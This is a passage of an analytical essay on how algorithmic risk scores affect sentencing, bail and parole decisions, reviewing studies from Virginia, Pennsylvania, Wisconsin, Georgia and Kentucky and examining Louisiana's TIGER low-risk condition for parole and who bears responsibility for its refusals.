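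The claim about reoffending is harder to accept. Among people for whom the tool recommended an alternative, about 14 percent reoffended if the judge agreed, compared with 25.7 percent if the judge chose incarceration. But judges may have incarcerated the people who looked most likely to reoffend. Suppose 100 people score low, and 40 of them have a serious drug problem that the tool does not record. Ten of those 40 will reoffend whatever the sentence, as will eight of the other 60. If a judge jails only the 40 with a drug problem, 25 percent of the people jailed will reoffend, compared with 13 percent of the rest, even though jail has no effect on reoffending.

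On that reading, the gap is evidence that the judges' departures were well informed, which is nearly the opposite of Ho's conclusion. Another possibility is that incarceration itself led people to reoffend, for example because they lost their jobs. Stevenson and Doleac's working paper counts against this. When they compared people near the cut-off, who were similar apart from the recommendation, incarceration reduced new convictions for up to seven years after sentencing, partly because incarcerated people have fewer chances to commit crimes. Their before-and-after comparison also avoids the selection problem, since it doesn't group defendants by the judge's decision.

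The two studies largely agree about race. Ho found that when the tool recommended an alternative, Black offenders were 6 percent less likely to get one than similar white offenders, and their jail terms were about a month longer. This shows that judges treated people with the same recommendation differently, but not that the tool caused the difference. Stevenson and Doleac found no clear sign that the statewide racial gap was smaller before Virginia adopted the tool. Ho suggests that judges should reconsider whenever they depart from the tool's recommendation. That might prevent some unjustifiably harsh sentences, but it would put the same pressure on judges who want to be lenient with a young defendant who has a high score.

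### Pennsylvania's ignored sentencing tool

Pennsylvania's judges were less likely to look at their tool than Virginia's were. Pruss (2023), in *Ghosting the Machine*, interviewed 23 people in the state's courts and related agencies, including 15 criminal court judges, about the tool introduced there in July 2020. Only two of the judges regularly consulted it, and neither could remember a case in which it had changed what they did. Others called it "useless," "boring" and "a non-thing."

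The tool scores people from 0 to 18 on age, gender, earlier convictions, type of offense and juvenile record. Someone under 21 gets 5 points for age and someone over 49 gets none. The judge never sees the total. If it is low or high, the words "Additional Information" appear on the sentencing form, and if it is in between, the form reads "NA." A judge who sees "Additional Information" cannot tell whether the score was low or high. The words are a suggestion to order a presentence report, which might help the judge decide whether the person is suitable for an alternative to prison.

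This odd design resulted from a compromise. In 2010 the legislature ordered the state's sentencing commission to develop a risk tool. Between 2017 and 2019 the commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile and many about racial bias. It responded by removing the most disputed features, including the display of the score, and by predicting reconviction instead of rearrest. The commission still had to deliver a tool, and the final version was less objectionable largely because it gave judges so little information.

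Pruss argues that a lack of confidence in the algorithm, the usual explanation for algorithm aversion, does not account for the judges' behavior. About half did worry that a formula overlooks the defendant's humanity, and one said they were "elected to be a judge, not a robot." But most wanted more data at sentencing, and a small majority supported using risk tools somewhere in the criminal process. Only one of the four strongest advocates of such tools regularly used this tool.

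Pruss attributes this to the institutions around the judges. Counties already had settled habits about presentence reports. Some judges ordered them in every trial case, others almost never did, and nobody Pruss interviewed wanted to change. The commission's compromises had removed information that judges might have found useful. The state had also explained the tool badly, partly because the pandemic disrupted the planned training. Several judges asked Pruss to show them where the recommendation appeared on the form. One did not believe the county had such a tool and telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

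Only 15 judges took part, 17 percent of those Pruss approached, and she discloses that she has joined campaigns against such technology. But judges who agree to discuss a risk tool probably know more about it than most, so actual use may be even lower than this sample suggests. The commission's own analysis also suggests low use, since it found no corresponding change in how often judges ordered reports.

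Judges may sometimes have served the tool's purpose better by ignoring it than by using it. A presentence report can take 60 days or more, and a low-risk defendant might spend that time in jail waiting for a sentence that would have been short anyway. One judge refused to keep someone in jail for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so."

Still, a judge who never looks at the form is not reviewing the tool's advice. If the tool began to flag the wrong people, the error would not affect these judges' sentences, but they would be unlikely to notice it. The commission complied with the legislature's order and judges kept full control of their sentences, but the state spent a decade on a reform that changed almost nothing.

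### Pennsylvania's parole board

The most encouraging result comes from Pennsylvania's parole board. The board received forecasts from a random forest, a machine-learning method that combines the predictions of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about a case. The forecasts distinguished people likely to be arrested for a violent crime from those likely to be arrested for a nonviolent one. *An Impact Assessment of Machine Learning Risk Forecasts on Parole Board Decisions* (Berk, 2017) evaluated what the board did with them.

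Berk used what he describes as a close approximation to a natural experiment. In a natural experiment of this kind, circumstances rather than researchers determine which cases get a forecast, much as a lottery would. If cases with and without forecasts are otherwise alike, any difference in the board's decisions is probably due to the forecasts. For rearrests, he used a more general form of the cut-off comparison that Stevenson and Doleac made in Virginia.

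The forecasts had no apparent effect on the share of prisoners the board released, but they seemed to change which prisoners it released. Berk concludes that, on balance, they reduced rearrests for both violent and nonviolent crimes. Suppose, for example, that a board releases 50 people a month. If forecasts lead it to refuse five people with a 60 percent risk of rearrest and release five with a 20 percent risk instead, it will still release 50 but can expect two fewer rearrests.

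Laqueur and Copus predicted similar gains for New York, but they simulated a board that followed the model. Berk's result is more relevant to sign-off because board members kept their discretion and outcomes still seem to have improved. Such forecasts may suit parole better than sentencing, since Virginia's judges had other aims, such as mercy for the young, that conflicted with the scores. A single board may also be easier to inform than judges in 120 separate courts.

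This evidence is limited to one board and one tool. Because it comes from a natural experiment, forecasts were not randomly assigned, and if the cases with forecasts differed from the others in some way that Berk did not measure, that difference could account for part of the result. Comparisons around a cut-off are also most reliable for people near it, and less informative about those with very high or very low forecasts. A lower rearrest rate also does not show that the board was right to refuse any particular person.

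Wider research is consistent with a modest benefit from risk tools but does not establish one. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review by Viljoen and colleagues in which the odds of reoffending were about 15 percent lower where officials used risk tools, but more than half of the 22 studies reviewed had a serious risk of bias. In a randomized trial, risk tools had no significant effect on judges' errors in pretrial release decisions.

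Berk's result also complicates the board's duty to give reasons. If the forecasts changed who was released, some prisoners stayed in prison because of a calculation spread over many decision trees, which is hard to explain to them even when no vendor keeps it secret.

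## Experiments on how a score changes human judgment

In Virginia and Pennsylvania, researchers had to infer a score's effects from court and parole records. Experiments measure those effects more directly by randomly choosing which cases include the score, so any systematic difference between the two groups must come from the score. Most of the experimental evidence concerns bail, the decision about whether someone under arrest must pay money to go free before trial, and some of it comes from members of the public instead of judges. None of it tests how a score affects parole boards' release decisions.

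### Judges sentencing a richer and a poorer defendant

Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan asked 340 judges to choose probation, jail or prison for the defendant in a hypothetical drug case. Palo Alto University's *The role of risk assessment instruments and algorithms in criminal justice* summarizes the experiment, which was published in 2020. Each judge read one of four versions of the case. In two, the defendant was a construction laborer who had dropped out of high school, and in the other two he was a computer technician with a degree. One version for each man included a risk assessment, and its content was the same for both. The table shows the probability that a judge chose jail or prison.

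| | Poorer defendant | Richer defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Without a risk assessment | 45.8% | 59.5% |
| With a risk assessment | 61.2% | 44.4% |

The assessment reversed which defendant the judges treated more leniently. It raised the likelihood of incarceration for the poorer defendant by about 15 percentage points and lowered it for the richer one by the same amount. The average likelihood for the two defendants stayed at about 53 percent, so a court that monitored only its overall incarceration rate would not have detected the change.

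The researchers think poverty can make a person seem less to blame for a past crime but more likely to commit another. Without an assessment, judges may have treated the laborer's hardship as a reason for mercy. The assessment drew their attention to future crime, and they may have read the same score as a sign of greater danger in the poorer man.

This study is the closest of those here to real sentencing, but it probably exaggerates the score's effect. The researchers chose a case in which either probation or incarceration was plausible, and they acknowledge that a score may matter less in a courtroom, where judges have fuller files and meet the parties. If the four groups were equal in size, about 85 judges read each version, so each percentage could be off by about 10 points. The reversal is therefore more certain than its size. As in Loomis's case, readers could not detect the score's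 influence from a judge's written reasons.

### What laypeople do with a score

Ben Green and Yiling Chen have tested whether people can tell good scores from bad ones. Their paper *Disparate Interactions* reports a controlled experiment on how laypeople use a risk score when they make the final judgment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately on average than the algorithm alone.

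Green and Chen (2021) sum up this and related research in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*. They report that people struggle to judge the quality of algorithmic advice, usually depart from it in the wrong cases, and respond to it differently depending on the defendant's race. Suppose a participant first guesses a 40 percent risk for both a Black and a white defendant, and a tool then gives both a score of 60 percent. If the participant moves to 55 percent for the Black defendant but only 45 percent for the white one, the final estimates are unequal. An audit of the formula would not find this bias, because it arises when the person reads the score.

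In the 2021 paper, Green and Chen asked whether a score also changes how much people care about risk. Skeem's experiment could not settle this, because its judges may have changed their estimates of each man's risk or given risk more weight in the sentence. To separate the two, Green and Chen compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk. Suppose that, among defendants they believe have a 40 percent chance of misconduct, people detain half without a score and 60 percent with one. Their belief is the same in both cases, but they act on it more harshly when they see a score.

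The researchers recruited 2,140 Americans online and gave them simulated decisions about pretrial detention or government loans for home improvements. The score improved participants' predictions in both settings, but it also changed how they acted on those predictions. In the loan task, participants became more cautious at every level of perceived risk, which cut lending by 8.3 percent. In the detention task, they became more sensitive to increases in risk, and the racial gap in detention grew by 1.9 percent. The gap can grow even if participants treat defendants they consider equally risky the same way. Suppose participants think Black defendants are on average 5 points riskier than white defendants. If each point of perceived risk raises the chance of detention by 0.8 points, the gap in detention is 4 points. If a score increases that effect to 1 point, the gap becomes 5 points.

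These effects are modest, and the participants were laypeople who faced no consequences for a bad decision. Green and Chen reply that judges show many of the same biases as the public, and that lay behavior in their earlier experiments closely matched what other researchers saw among judges. But professionals can also react differently, and some judges resist scores because they dislike the idea of a tool replacing or monitoring them. The experiment is better evidence that this shift can happen than of how large it would be on a parole board. If it did happen there, members might give less weight to rehabilitation or fairness even though no legislature had told them to.

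### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested how the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) affected real bail decisions. The PSA uses nine facts about age and criminal history to score the risk that a person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A second formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature, with no money due. The official deciding bail saw the scores and recommendation in a randomly chosen half of hearings.

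The latest analysis by Kosuke Imai and his co-authors, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The counts come from an earlier version (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024).

| Official's decision and tool's recommendation | Score withheld | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release on a signature | 510 | 543 |
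| Both for cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Official for release, tool for bail | 195 | 162 |
| Official for bail, tool for release | 89 | 70 |
| Share of cases in which they differed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

Comparison with the group without scores shows how much of the officials' agreement with the tool was deference. Officials agreed with the tool in about 75 percent of cases when they saw its score and in 70 percent when they did not. On balance, the score brought about 6 decisions in every 100 into line with the tool. The share of people who had to post cash bail hardly changed, at 25.2 percent without scores and 25.6 percent with them. A parole board could use the same design to learn how much its own scores affect decisions.

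The researchers considered two kinds of mistake: requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and releasing someone on a signature who then commits a new crime. The first kind can't be counted directly because of the selective labels problem, but random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference between the two groups. Suppose each group has 1,000 people, and the same unknown number in each, say 750, would stay out of trouble if released on a signature. If officials without scores release 560 of these people on a signature, they impose bail needlessly on 190. If officials with scores release 570, they impose it needlessly on 180. The difference is 10 whatever the unknown number is.

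Using this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing the score did not detectably change the rate of mistakes. They also estimated that the tool's recommendations, if final, would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the officials did. The officials' decisions were clearly preferable if one unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new crime. At lower ratios, the researchers could not tell from the data which was better.

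Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) report similar final results from the trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent received a signature release when officials saw the score, compared with 58 percent when they did not. But across all scores, 28 percent of people whose scores were shown to officials were linked to new criminal activity before their cases ended, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference small enough to be chance. The groups also did not differ detectably in missed court dates, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

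Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, people with high scores were only slightly more likely to get into trouble than people with low ones, so the tool could add little useful information. Second, bail seemed to deter only about 5 percent of people, so changing the bail decision could not do much. The first reason applies equally to parole and sentencing, where many tools also predict weakly. The second does not, because a person refused parole stays in prison and cannot commit crimes outside it. A score that changed which prisoners went free could therefore affect crime more than this one did.

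One weakness of the trial is that the same officials handled cases with and without scores. They might have learned from the tool which facts to look for and then looked for them in the other cases too, which would hide some of the tool's effect. The 2025 analysis covers only first arrests, partly to reduce concern about this spillover.

### Georgia parole officers who override the tool

In Georgia, a tool scores people on parole from 1 to 10 and recommends a level of supervision: standard for scores up to 5, high for 6 to 8, and specialized for 9 and 10. Parole officers can override it. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied people released on parole from 2013 to 2015, focusing on 8,352 whose scores were near a boundary between levels. Powell works for the state agency that supervises people on parole.

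| Officer's decision | People | Rearrested within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the tool | 6,157 | 62% |
| Chose stricter supervision | 1,254 | 55% |
| Chose lighter supervision | 941 | 63% |

Officers departed from the tool in 26 percent of these cases. We can't tell from the raw rearrest rates whether the overrides worked, because officers may have overridden the tool for people who differed in other ways. Assamidanov and Powell therefore rely on the random assignment of officers to parolees. When similar people are assigned by chance to a strict or a lenient officer, a difference in their later arrests is more likely to come from supervision. They conclude that stricter overrides reduced reoffending and that more lenient ones had no significant effect.

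Officers could have achieved this result without predicting reoffending better than the tool. If closer supervision lowered everyone's chance of rearrest by 7 percentage points, an officer who chose people for it at random would also get lower rearrest rates. To show skill, the study would have to find that officers chose people who were riskier than their scores suggested or who benefited more than others from closer supervision. The finding about leniency is more useful to an agency with few staff, since it suggests officers could relax supervision for some people without more arrests.

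Officers seem to have responded to something other than the general risk of arrest. Parolees they supervised more strictly than the tool recommended had served an average of 2.5 years in prison, compared with 1.7 years for those for whom they followed the tool. The more strictly supervised group also had more prior arrests for violence but fewer for drugs, and were less likely to be white. The published percentages imply that officers chose stricter supervision for about 17 percent of Black parolees and 13 percent of white parolees. Differences in their records may explain some of that gap.

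The paper is also unclear about its key assumption, that parolees were randomly assigned to officers. It says in one place that the researchers "exploited" random assignment and in another that they implemented it, though the cases were several years old. If supervisors gave difficult parolees to particular officers, the comparison would be much weaker. Even if the result is right, it concerns supervision after release, when an officer can see how someone is doing and adjust, whereas a parole board has to decide before that evidence exists.

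### A recommendation as cover against blame

Kentucky's bail reform offers evidence on a different question: whether official advice changes the consequences of a decision for the person who signs it. The state has used points-based assessments of defendants awaiting trial since 1976. In early 2011, the total put each defendant in a low, moderate or high risk band, and a court officer could tell the judge the band by telephone. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants in the low or moderate band. The law didn't change how risk was calculated and made no recommendation for defendants in the high band.

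Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analyzed about 131,000 of these decisions. Before the law, judges required no money from 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants. Afterward the share rose by about 15 percentage points, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants.

Albright explains this with a simple model in which judges care only about criticism. A judge requires money bail when:

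*chance of detention × cost of detaining someone < chance of misconduct × blame for releasing someone who goes on to offend*

Suppose bail carries a 50 percent chance of detention and the judge puts the downside of detaining someone at 2, so the left side is 1. If the chance of misconduct is 20 percent and the blame for it is 8, the right side is 1.6 and the judge requires bail. Now suppose the law recommends release, and being able to point to that recommendation halves the blame to 4. The right side falls to 0.8 and the judge releases the defendant, even though the judge's estimate of risk has not changed.

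The 2011 law also required judges to consider the risk bands, which had been optional, so some judges may have been reacting to new information. Albright estimates that judges had already used the bands in about 80 percent of cases. After allowing for the rest, the recommendation itself raised releases without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for people just below the high-risk cut-off, an increase of 30 to 40 percent. The clearest evidence comes from people accused of misdemeanors who had no risk factors. Judges had little need for a tool to see that these people were low-risk, yet their releases without money bail rose by 14 to 15 points from 66 percent.

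This is good evidence that the recommendation did more than inform judges about risk. It is weaker evidence that blame was the reason, because Albright observed judges' decisions but not their motives. Judges may have felt obliged to respect the legislature's wishes, or found it easier to accept a default than to justify departing from it. Albright presents reduced liability as an explanation consistent with the results, not a proven one, and another abstract of the paper refers more broadly to recommendations "changing the cost of certain decisions."

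Other evidence makes the blame explanation more plausible. Virginia judges had said that a low score makes leniency safer for them. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that bail judges facing reelection were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterward, and pretrial misconduct hardly changed. A judge worried about voters has a reason to avoid releasing someone against official advice.

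In Elish's moral crumple zone, a human takes the blame for a system. Kentucky's recommendation may instead have protected judges, since, as Albright told Camner McKay (2025) in *Who decides?*, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature." That may be fair. A cut-off of 4 points would have matched what judges were already doing, so the legislature made a deliberate policy choice when it set the cut-off at 14. Voters can hold legislators responsible for a public choice more easily than they could hold an agency or a vendor responsible for a cut-off set without publicity.

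On a parole board, a recommendation to release would give members the same protection from blame, while a "high" score could make release harder to defend. Some defendants and prisoners may also benefit less than others when officials have this protection. In slides on an earlier version of the Kentucky study, Albright reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk.

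### Language models and parole cases

Ben-Michael and colleagues also tested Llama3, an open general-purpose language model. They gave it the same facts that the Wisconsin tool used and asked whether to impose cash bail. Like the tool, it would have imposed unnecessary bail more often than the officials did. Llama3 is now well behind the best models and was given only a short list of facts, so this result is a poor guide to what a current model could do with a full case file.

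*Machine Learning Models in Parole Decision-Making* (2026), a pilot study, compares recommendations from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini with human decisions in 150 cases involving sexual, drug-related and violent offenses. The sample is small. If the cases were evenly divided, each type would have 50, and a 70 percent agreement rate for one type could be off by 13 points in either direction.

The main problem is that agreement with past decisions does not measure accuracy, and a larger sample would not fix this. A model that agreed with a board in every case would reproduce all of the board's mistakes, and one that often disagreed might be better or worse than the board. To find out, researchers would need to know what happened to the people released, and they would still face the selective labels problem for those refused. This kind of comparison also cannot show whether a board member would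 decide differently after reading the model's recommendation.

### Why the results differ

People who see a score or a recommendation move toward it, but usually not far. In one experiment described by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, laypeople changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases, close to the net shift in Wisconsin. Kentucky's effect was larger, probably because its judges had been requiring money for release from most low- and moderate-risk defendants before a law required them to stop. Wisconsin officials were already releasing three-quarters of people on a signature before they saw any score.

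The starting point also helps explain why scores improved the accuracy of laypeople but not of Wisconsin's officials. An experienced official who hears from both lawyers has less to learn from a formula than a layperson who has only a short description of a stranger. For the same reason, laypeople may be worse than professionals at spotting bad advice. Chouldechova (2022) found that child-welfare staff followed a tool less when it showed them a wrong score.

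The Wisconsin trial is harder to reconcile with research on bail elsewhere. Wisconsin officials made fewer unnecessary bail decisions than the tool would have. But NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* reports that 90 percent of judges in another study did worse than the algorithm when they could overrule it. Those judges rejected 12 percent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 percent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The two studies involved different tools and courts, and a weak tool is easier to beat. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the judges who outperformed the algorithm were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, and that those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, a weak predictor of pretrial misconduct.

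Findings on fairness also differ partly because the studies cover different cases. Skeem and her colleagues chose a borderline case, in which a judge's view of the defendant could easily change the sentence. The Wisconsin trial averaged results across all kinds of hearings, including many in which the official and the tool would have agreed anyway. A court could therefore find no overall change in disparity and still treat poorer defendants more harshly in close cases.

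## Louisiana: a score that removes the parole board's decision

Judges in Virginia and bail officials in Wisconsin could always decide against the score, but since August 2024 Louisiana's parole board has had no power, with few exceptions, to release a prisoner unless a risk tool called TIGER rates that person low-risk. Prisoners rated moderate or high risk do not get a hearing, so no board member considers their case or signs a refusal.

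### A tool for assigning services

TIGER stands for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist at Louisiana State University, and Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who taught there, developed it with the state corrections department and federal money. Nordyke told ProPublica in 2025 that they wanted to identify the prisoners most likely to reoffend and give them addiction counseling, therapy and job training. A 2017 grant record from the federal Bureau of Justice Assistance describes a similar plan to provide services to 1,000 people at moderate to high risk. Under the 2024 law, the same ratings disqualify people from parole.

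LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) puts TIGER's accuracy at 80 percent or more, compared with 62 percent for LARNA, the 13-question tool it replaced. The developers used 15 years of records covering more than 100,000 people released from Louisiana's prisons. LSU does not define "accuracy." It reports that 42 percent of people returned to prison within five years, so a forecast that nobody would return would have been right 58 percent of the time. An overall figure also does not show how often people with a moderate rating return, which a legislature would need to know before excluding all of them.

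The score counts facts such as the person's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations. ProPublica found that it leaves out anything people have done in prison to rehabilitate themselves. Under the invented points table, someone with four convictions and a breach of parole would similarly have at least 7 points, which is high, and no course or clean disciplinary record could remove any of them. A prisoner might still get a mistaken entry corrected.

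Facts that don't change are useful for deciding who needs help at the start of a sentence, but a parole board has to judge whether the person has changed since then. If the counseling works, the score will be most out of date for the people it helped most.

### From one factor to a condition

Louisiana's parole law included a low-risk rating before TIGER existed, as the Louisiana Legislature's *HB No. 195* (2010) shows. Until 2018 the board consulted LARNA, and TIGER played no regular part in parole. In at least one exception, according to LSU, a TIGER score calculated specially for Andrew Hundley's hearing helped him win release in 2016.

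From 2018, board members weighed TIGER scores alongside other evidence. Tony Marabella, a former judge who served on the board, told ProPublica that he cared more about disciplinary records and completed programs than the scores. Some of his colleagues refused parole to everyone with a moderate or high score. LSU promoted the tool in 2021 as a guide to who should get parole, so its developers seem to have meant it for more than rehabilitation, but they did not present it as a way to deny people a hearing.

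The Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024), which became Act 11, contains both the old and new rules. They compare as follows for a typical three-member panel.

| | Before August 2024 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed for someone rated low-risk who met the other conditions | Two of three | Three of three |
| Votes needed for someone rated moderate or high | Three of three | No number is enough |
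| Time without a major disciplinary offense | 12 months, for release by majority vote | 36 months, for any release |

Under the old law, a high score made parole harder to get, but the board still made the decision. The new law required a unanimous vote and extended most of the old conditions for release by majority vote to everyone.

Louisiana's current statute, *RS 15:574.2*, allows parole "only if" the prisoner has a low-risk rating from a validated tool approved by the corrections secretary. It does not name TIGER or set a cut-off. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the risk thresholds to the corrections department. The department could therefore change who qualifies by moving a threshold or approving another tool, without a legislative vote. In Kentucky, by contrast, legislators set the cut-off for bail themselves.

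The statute also bars the board from granting parole to people with higher scores, but has no provision denying them a hearing. Elsewhere it still requires the board to consider each prisoner's conduct, attitude and education in prison before the parole eligibility date. But the state treats the score as a test of eligibility, so the board never hears this evidence from people whose scores are too high.

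A separate law ended parole for nearly everyone whose offense took place on or after August 1, 2024 (FindLaw, *Louisiana Revised Statutes Tit. 15, § 574.22. Parole ineligibility*). The low-risk rule therefore mainly affects people who committed their crimes before that date, and their number will shrink.

### Alonzo Allen and Calvin Alexander

In 2012 a court sentenced Alonzo Allen to 40 years for drug offenses and carrying a gun. The state had revoked his parole twice before, and TIGER rated him a moderate risk. When he came before the board in 2021, his warden praised his work on his addiction and said he had kept taking classes after they could no longer shorten his sentence. Board member Alvin Roche' Jr. asked him, "Is it possible that this instrument might be wrong?" Allen said it was possible. The panel released him by a unanimous vote, which the law then required for someone with his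 rating.

Calvin Alexander had the same score and a similar record. He was 70, nearly blind and in a wheelchair, and more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offenses. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade, enrolled in drug treatment and kept a clean disciplinary record. The board was due to hear his case in September 2024, but two months earlier prison officials wrote to say he was no longer eligible. An old parole violation for drinking and staying out after curfew had counted heavily in his score.

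By April 2025 Allen had spent nearly four years on parole without a violation and was working full-time as a truck driver. This doesn't prove that his score was wrong, because many people rated moderate will never reoffend. Alexander lost the chance to present his age, illness and recent conduct to someone who could act on them, though the board might still have denied him release.

### Why paroles fell

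According to the corrections department, about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had a moderate or high rating in 2025. Not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. The board told ProPublica that it had canceled at least 70 hearings between August 1 and December 13, 2024, because of risk scores. Paroles fell from an average of 32 a month in 2023 to six a month after the law took effect.

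The cancellations alone are too few to explain that drop. There were 70 in four and a half months, or about 16 a month, so even if the board would have paroled everyone affected, they would account for only about 16 of the 26 fewer paroles a month. The count leaves out people who never got a hearing date because of their score, so the rule's full effect is probably larger.

Much of the fall also seems to have come before the rule. The board granted parole 71 times in 2024. At six a month, about 30 of those grants came after August 1, leaving about 41 for the previous seven months, which is also about six a month. The estimate is rough because the monthly average comes from the department and the annual total from the board. One likely reason for the early fall is that Governor Jeff Landry, who took office that January, had appointed new members who needed training. Hearings resumed under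 them only on March 20, according to the Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *2024 Annual Report* (2025).

ProPublica later compared Landry's first two years with the two years before.

| | Two years before Landry | Landry's first two years |
|---|---|---|
| Hearings | 1,785 | 714 |
| People paroled | 858 | 185 |
| Share of hearings that led to parole | 48% | 26% |

The board would have paroled about 343 people if only the number of hearings had changed, and about 463 if only the grant rate had changed. The low-risk rule helps explain the change in hearings but not the change in the grant rate. By keeping out people with higher scores, the rule should have left the board with easier cases and raised the grant rate.

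The unanimity requirement is one reason the rate fell instead. Suppose each of three members would vote for release in 70 percent of cases, independently of the others. At least two would vote for release in 78 percent of cases, but all three would in only 34 percent. Real panels agree more often because some cases are clear to everyone, but a single member can now block any release. In July 2025, Steve Prator cast the only vote against releasing Tyrone Charles, who had served three decades for an armed robbery he committed at 20. Prator was police chief when the city's detectives investigated the robbery.

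Landry has appointed five of the seven members, and two of them, including Prator, have voted for parole in only about 21 percent of cases. The board's executive director, Francis Abbott, also points to a trend that began before Landry. A 2017 reform made many people convicted of nonviolent crimes eligible, and after they left, a larger share of the remaining prisoners had convictions for violence or sex offenses.

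Paroles recovered slightly in 2025, when the board granted 114 after 391 hearings. Nearly all the prisoners at those hearings must have had a low-risk rating, yet the board refused parole to 277 of them. The board can still override a score, but almost exclusively to keep someone in prison.

### Efficiency, safety and their critics

Senator Patrick McMath, who wrote the law, argued that unrealistic applications were delaying the most deserving prisoners and that the bill would make the system more efficient. But ProPublica reports that the board's caseload had already fallen by 40 percent between 2016 and 2023, which makes a backlog less likely, though it does not rule one out. Screening also changes outcomes if the board would have released some of the people screened out, as it released Allen in 2021.

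Landry appeals to safety and says early release insults victims. A strict rule has some merit, since board members can misjudge risk and a formula treats people with the same record alike. But Louisiana lets the formula overrule the board only when the formula is harsher. Laqueur and Copus's projected gains for New York depended on releasing low-risk people as well as holding high-risk ones, and in Louisiana a low score doesn't guarantee release.

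Past results give little support to the idea that the board was too lenient. In the department's 2023 figures, 22.2 percent of people released on parole returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3 percent of those released at the end of their sentences. The gap suggests that the board chose reasonably well, though it doesn't prove that parole prevents crime, since the board picked people it expected to do well.

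In 2025 the legislature waived the low-risk rule for certain prisoners facing deportation. ProPublica's *Louisiana Virtually Eliminated Parole. Now It's Releasing Prisoners to Deport Them* describes hearings that August at which a panel released nine men after a few minutes each, only one of whom would otherwise have been eligible. Abbott says this is fundamentally different from parole for people who have shown they are ready for supervision in the community, and that these prisoners are in the country unlawfully and have criminal convictions. The exemption still shows that legislators will set the score aside when they have another aim.

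Critics also argue that the law punishes people retroactively. Sonja Starr, a law professor, told ProPublica that the chance of parole has traditionally been part of a sentence, so removing it may violate the constitutional ban on increasing punishment after the crime. Clarke's *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation* reports that a federal appeals court thought Texas might have broken this ban by requiring more votes to parole a man convicted in 1975. Louisiana's rule is stricter because no number of votes can help Alexander. The state could answer that the law did not lengthen his sentence and that nobody ever had a right to parole. No court appears to have ruled on the low-risk condition.

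The objection about race is based on what the tool counts. Megan Stevenson, co-author of the Virginia study, points out that Black and white people use illegal drugs at similar rates, but police arrest Black people more often, so counting drug convictions raises their scores. Counting work history penalizes people from places with few jobs. Nearly two-thirds of Louisiana's prisoners are Black. These are good reasons to expect a racial disparity, but measuring it would require a count, by race, of the people the rule excludes.

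The strongest objection is that TIGER was meant to help staff assign services. If it wrongly rates someone moderate for that purpose, the person gets counseling they may not need. The same mistake now denies them a parole hearing and may keep them in prison for years longer. A cut-off that is sensible for assigning services can be far too strict for deciding who is eligible for parole. The Prison Policy Initiative's *An Act of Regression* (2024) adds that taking away parole removes a major incentive to join programs and obey prison rules.

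*Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) cites a forecast that Landry's rollback of parole will double the prison population by 2034 and require about $2 billion in new prisons. That forecast covers much more than the low-risk rule, and by January 2026 the population had grown by only about 1,700.

### Who refused Alexander?

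In the Loomis case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court told judges that a risk score must not determine a sentence, then had to guess whether one had. In Louisiana, the score clearly determined the outcome, as the legislature intended. This makes responsibility clearer in one respect than under an advisory score, because voters can see who passed the law and vote them out.

Responsibility for a particular refusal is harder to see, because everyone involved can truthfully say that someone else made an essential part of the decision. The Louisiana Board of Pardons and Committee on Parole's *Parole Eligibility and Types of Parole* (2024) states that the board "has no authority in determining when an inmate is eligible." The Louisiana Administrative Code's *Regular Parole* gives that job to the corrections department. The department applies a condition that the legislature wrote, using a formula that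 university researchers helped build.

The department and McMath declined interviews and did not answer ProPublica's questions about the rule, and board policy kept the members from commenting. The board's chair, Sheryl Ranatza, provided a one-sentence statement that the reforms would enhance public safety. None of these responses explained why Alexander's record made him a moderate risk.

Responsibility can still be divided fairly. Legislators should answer for making the score binding, and the corrections secretary for approving the tool and showing that its ratings are reliable enough for this use. The department should answer for the accuracy of each person's data and explain each rating. The board is responsible for refusing people it has heard, but not for Alexander's case. The law gives no one the power to decide that a correctly calculated score is a poor guide to the person, which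 Roche' could do in 2021 because he had a vote.

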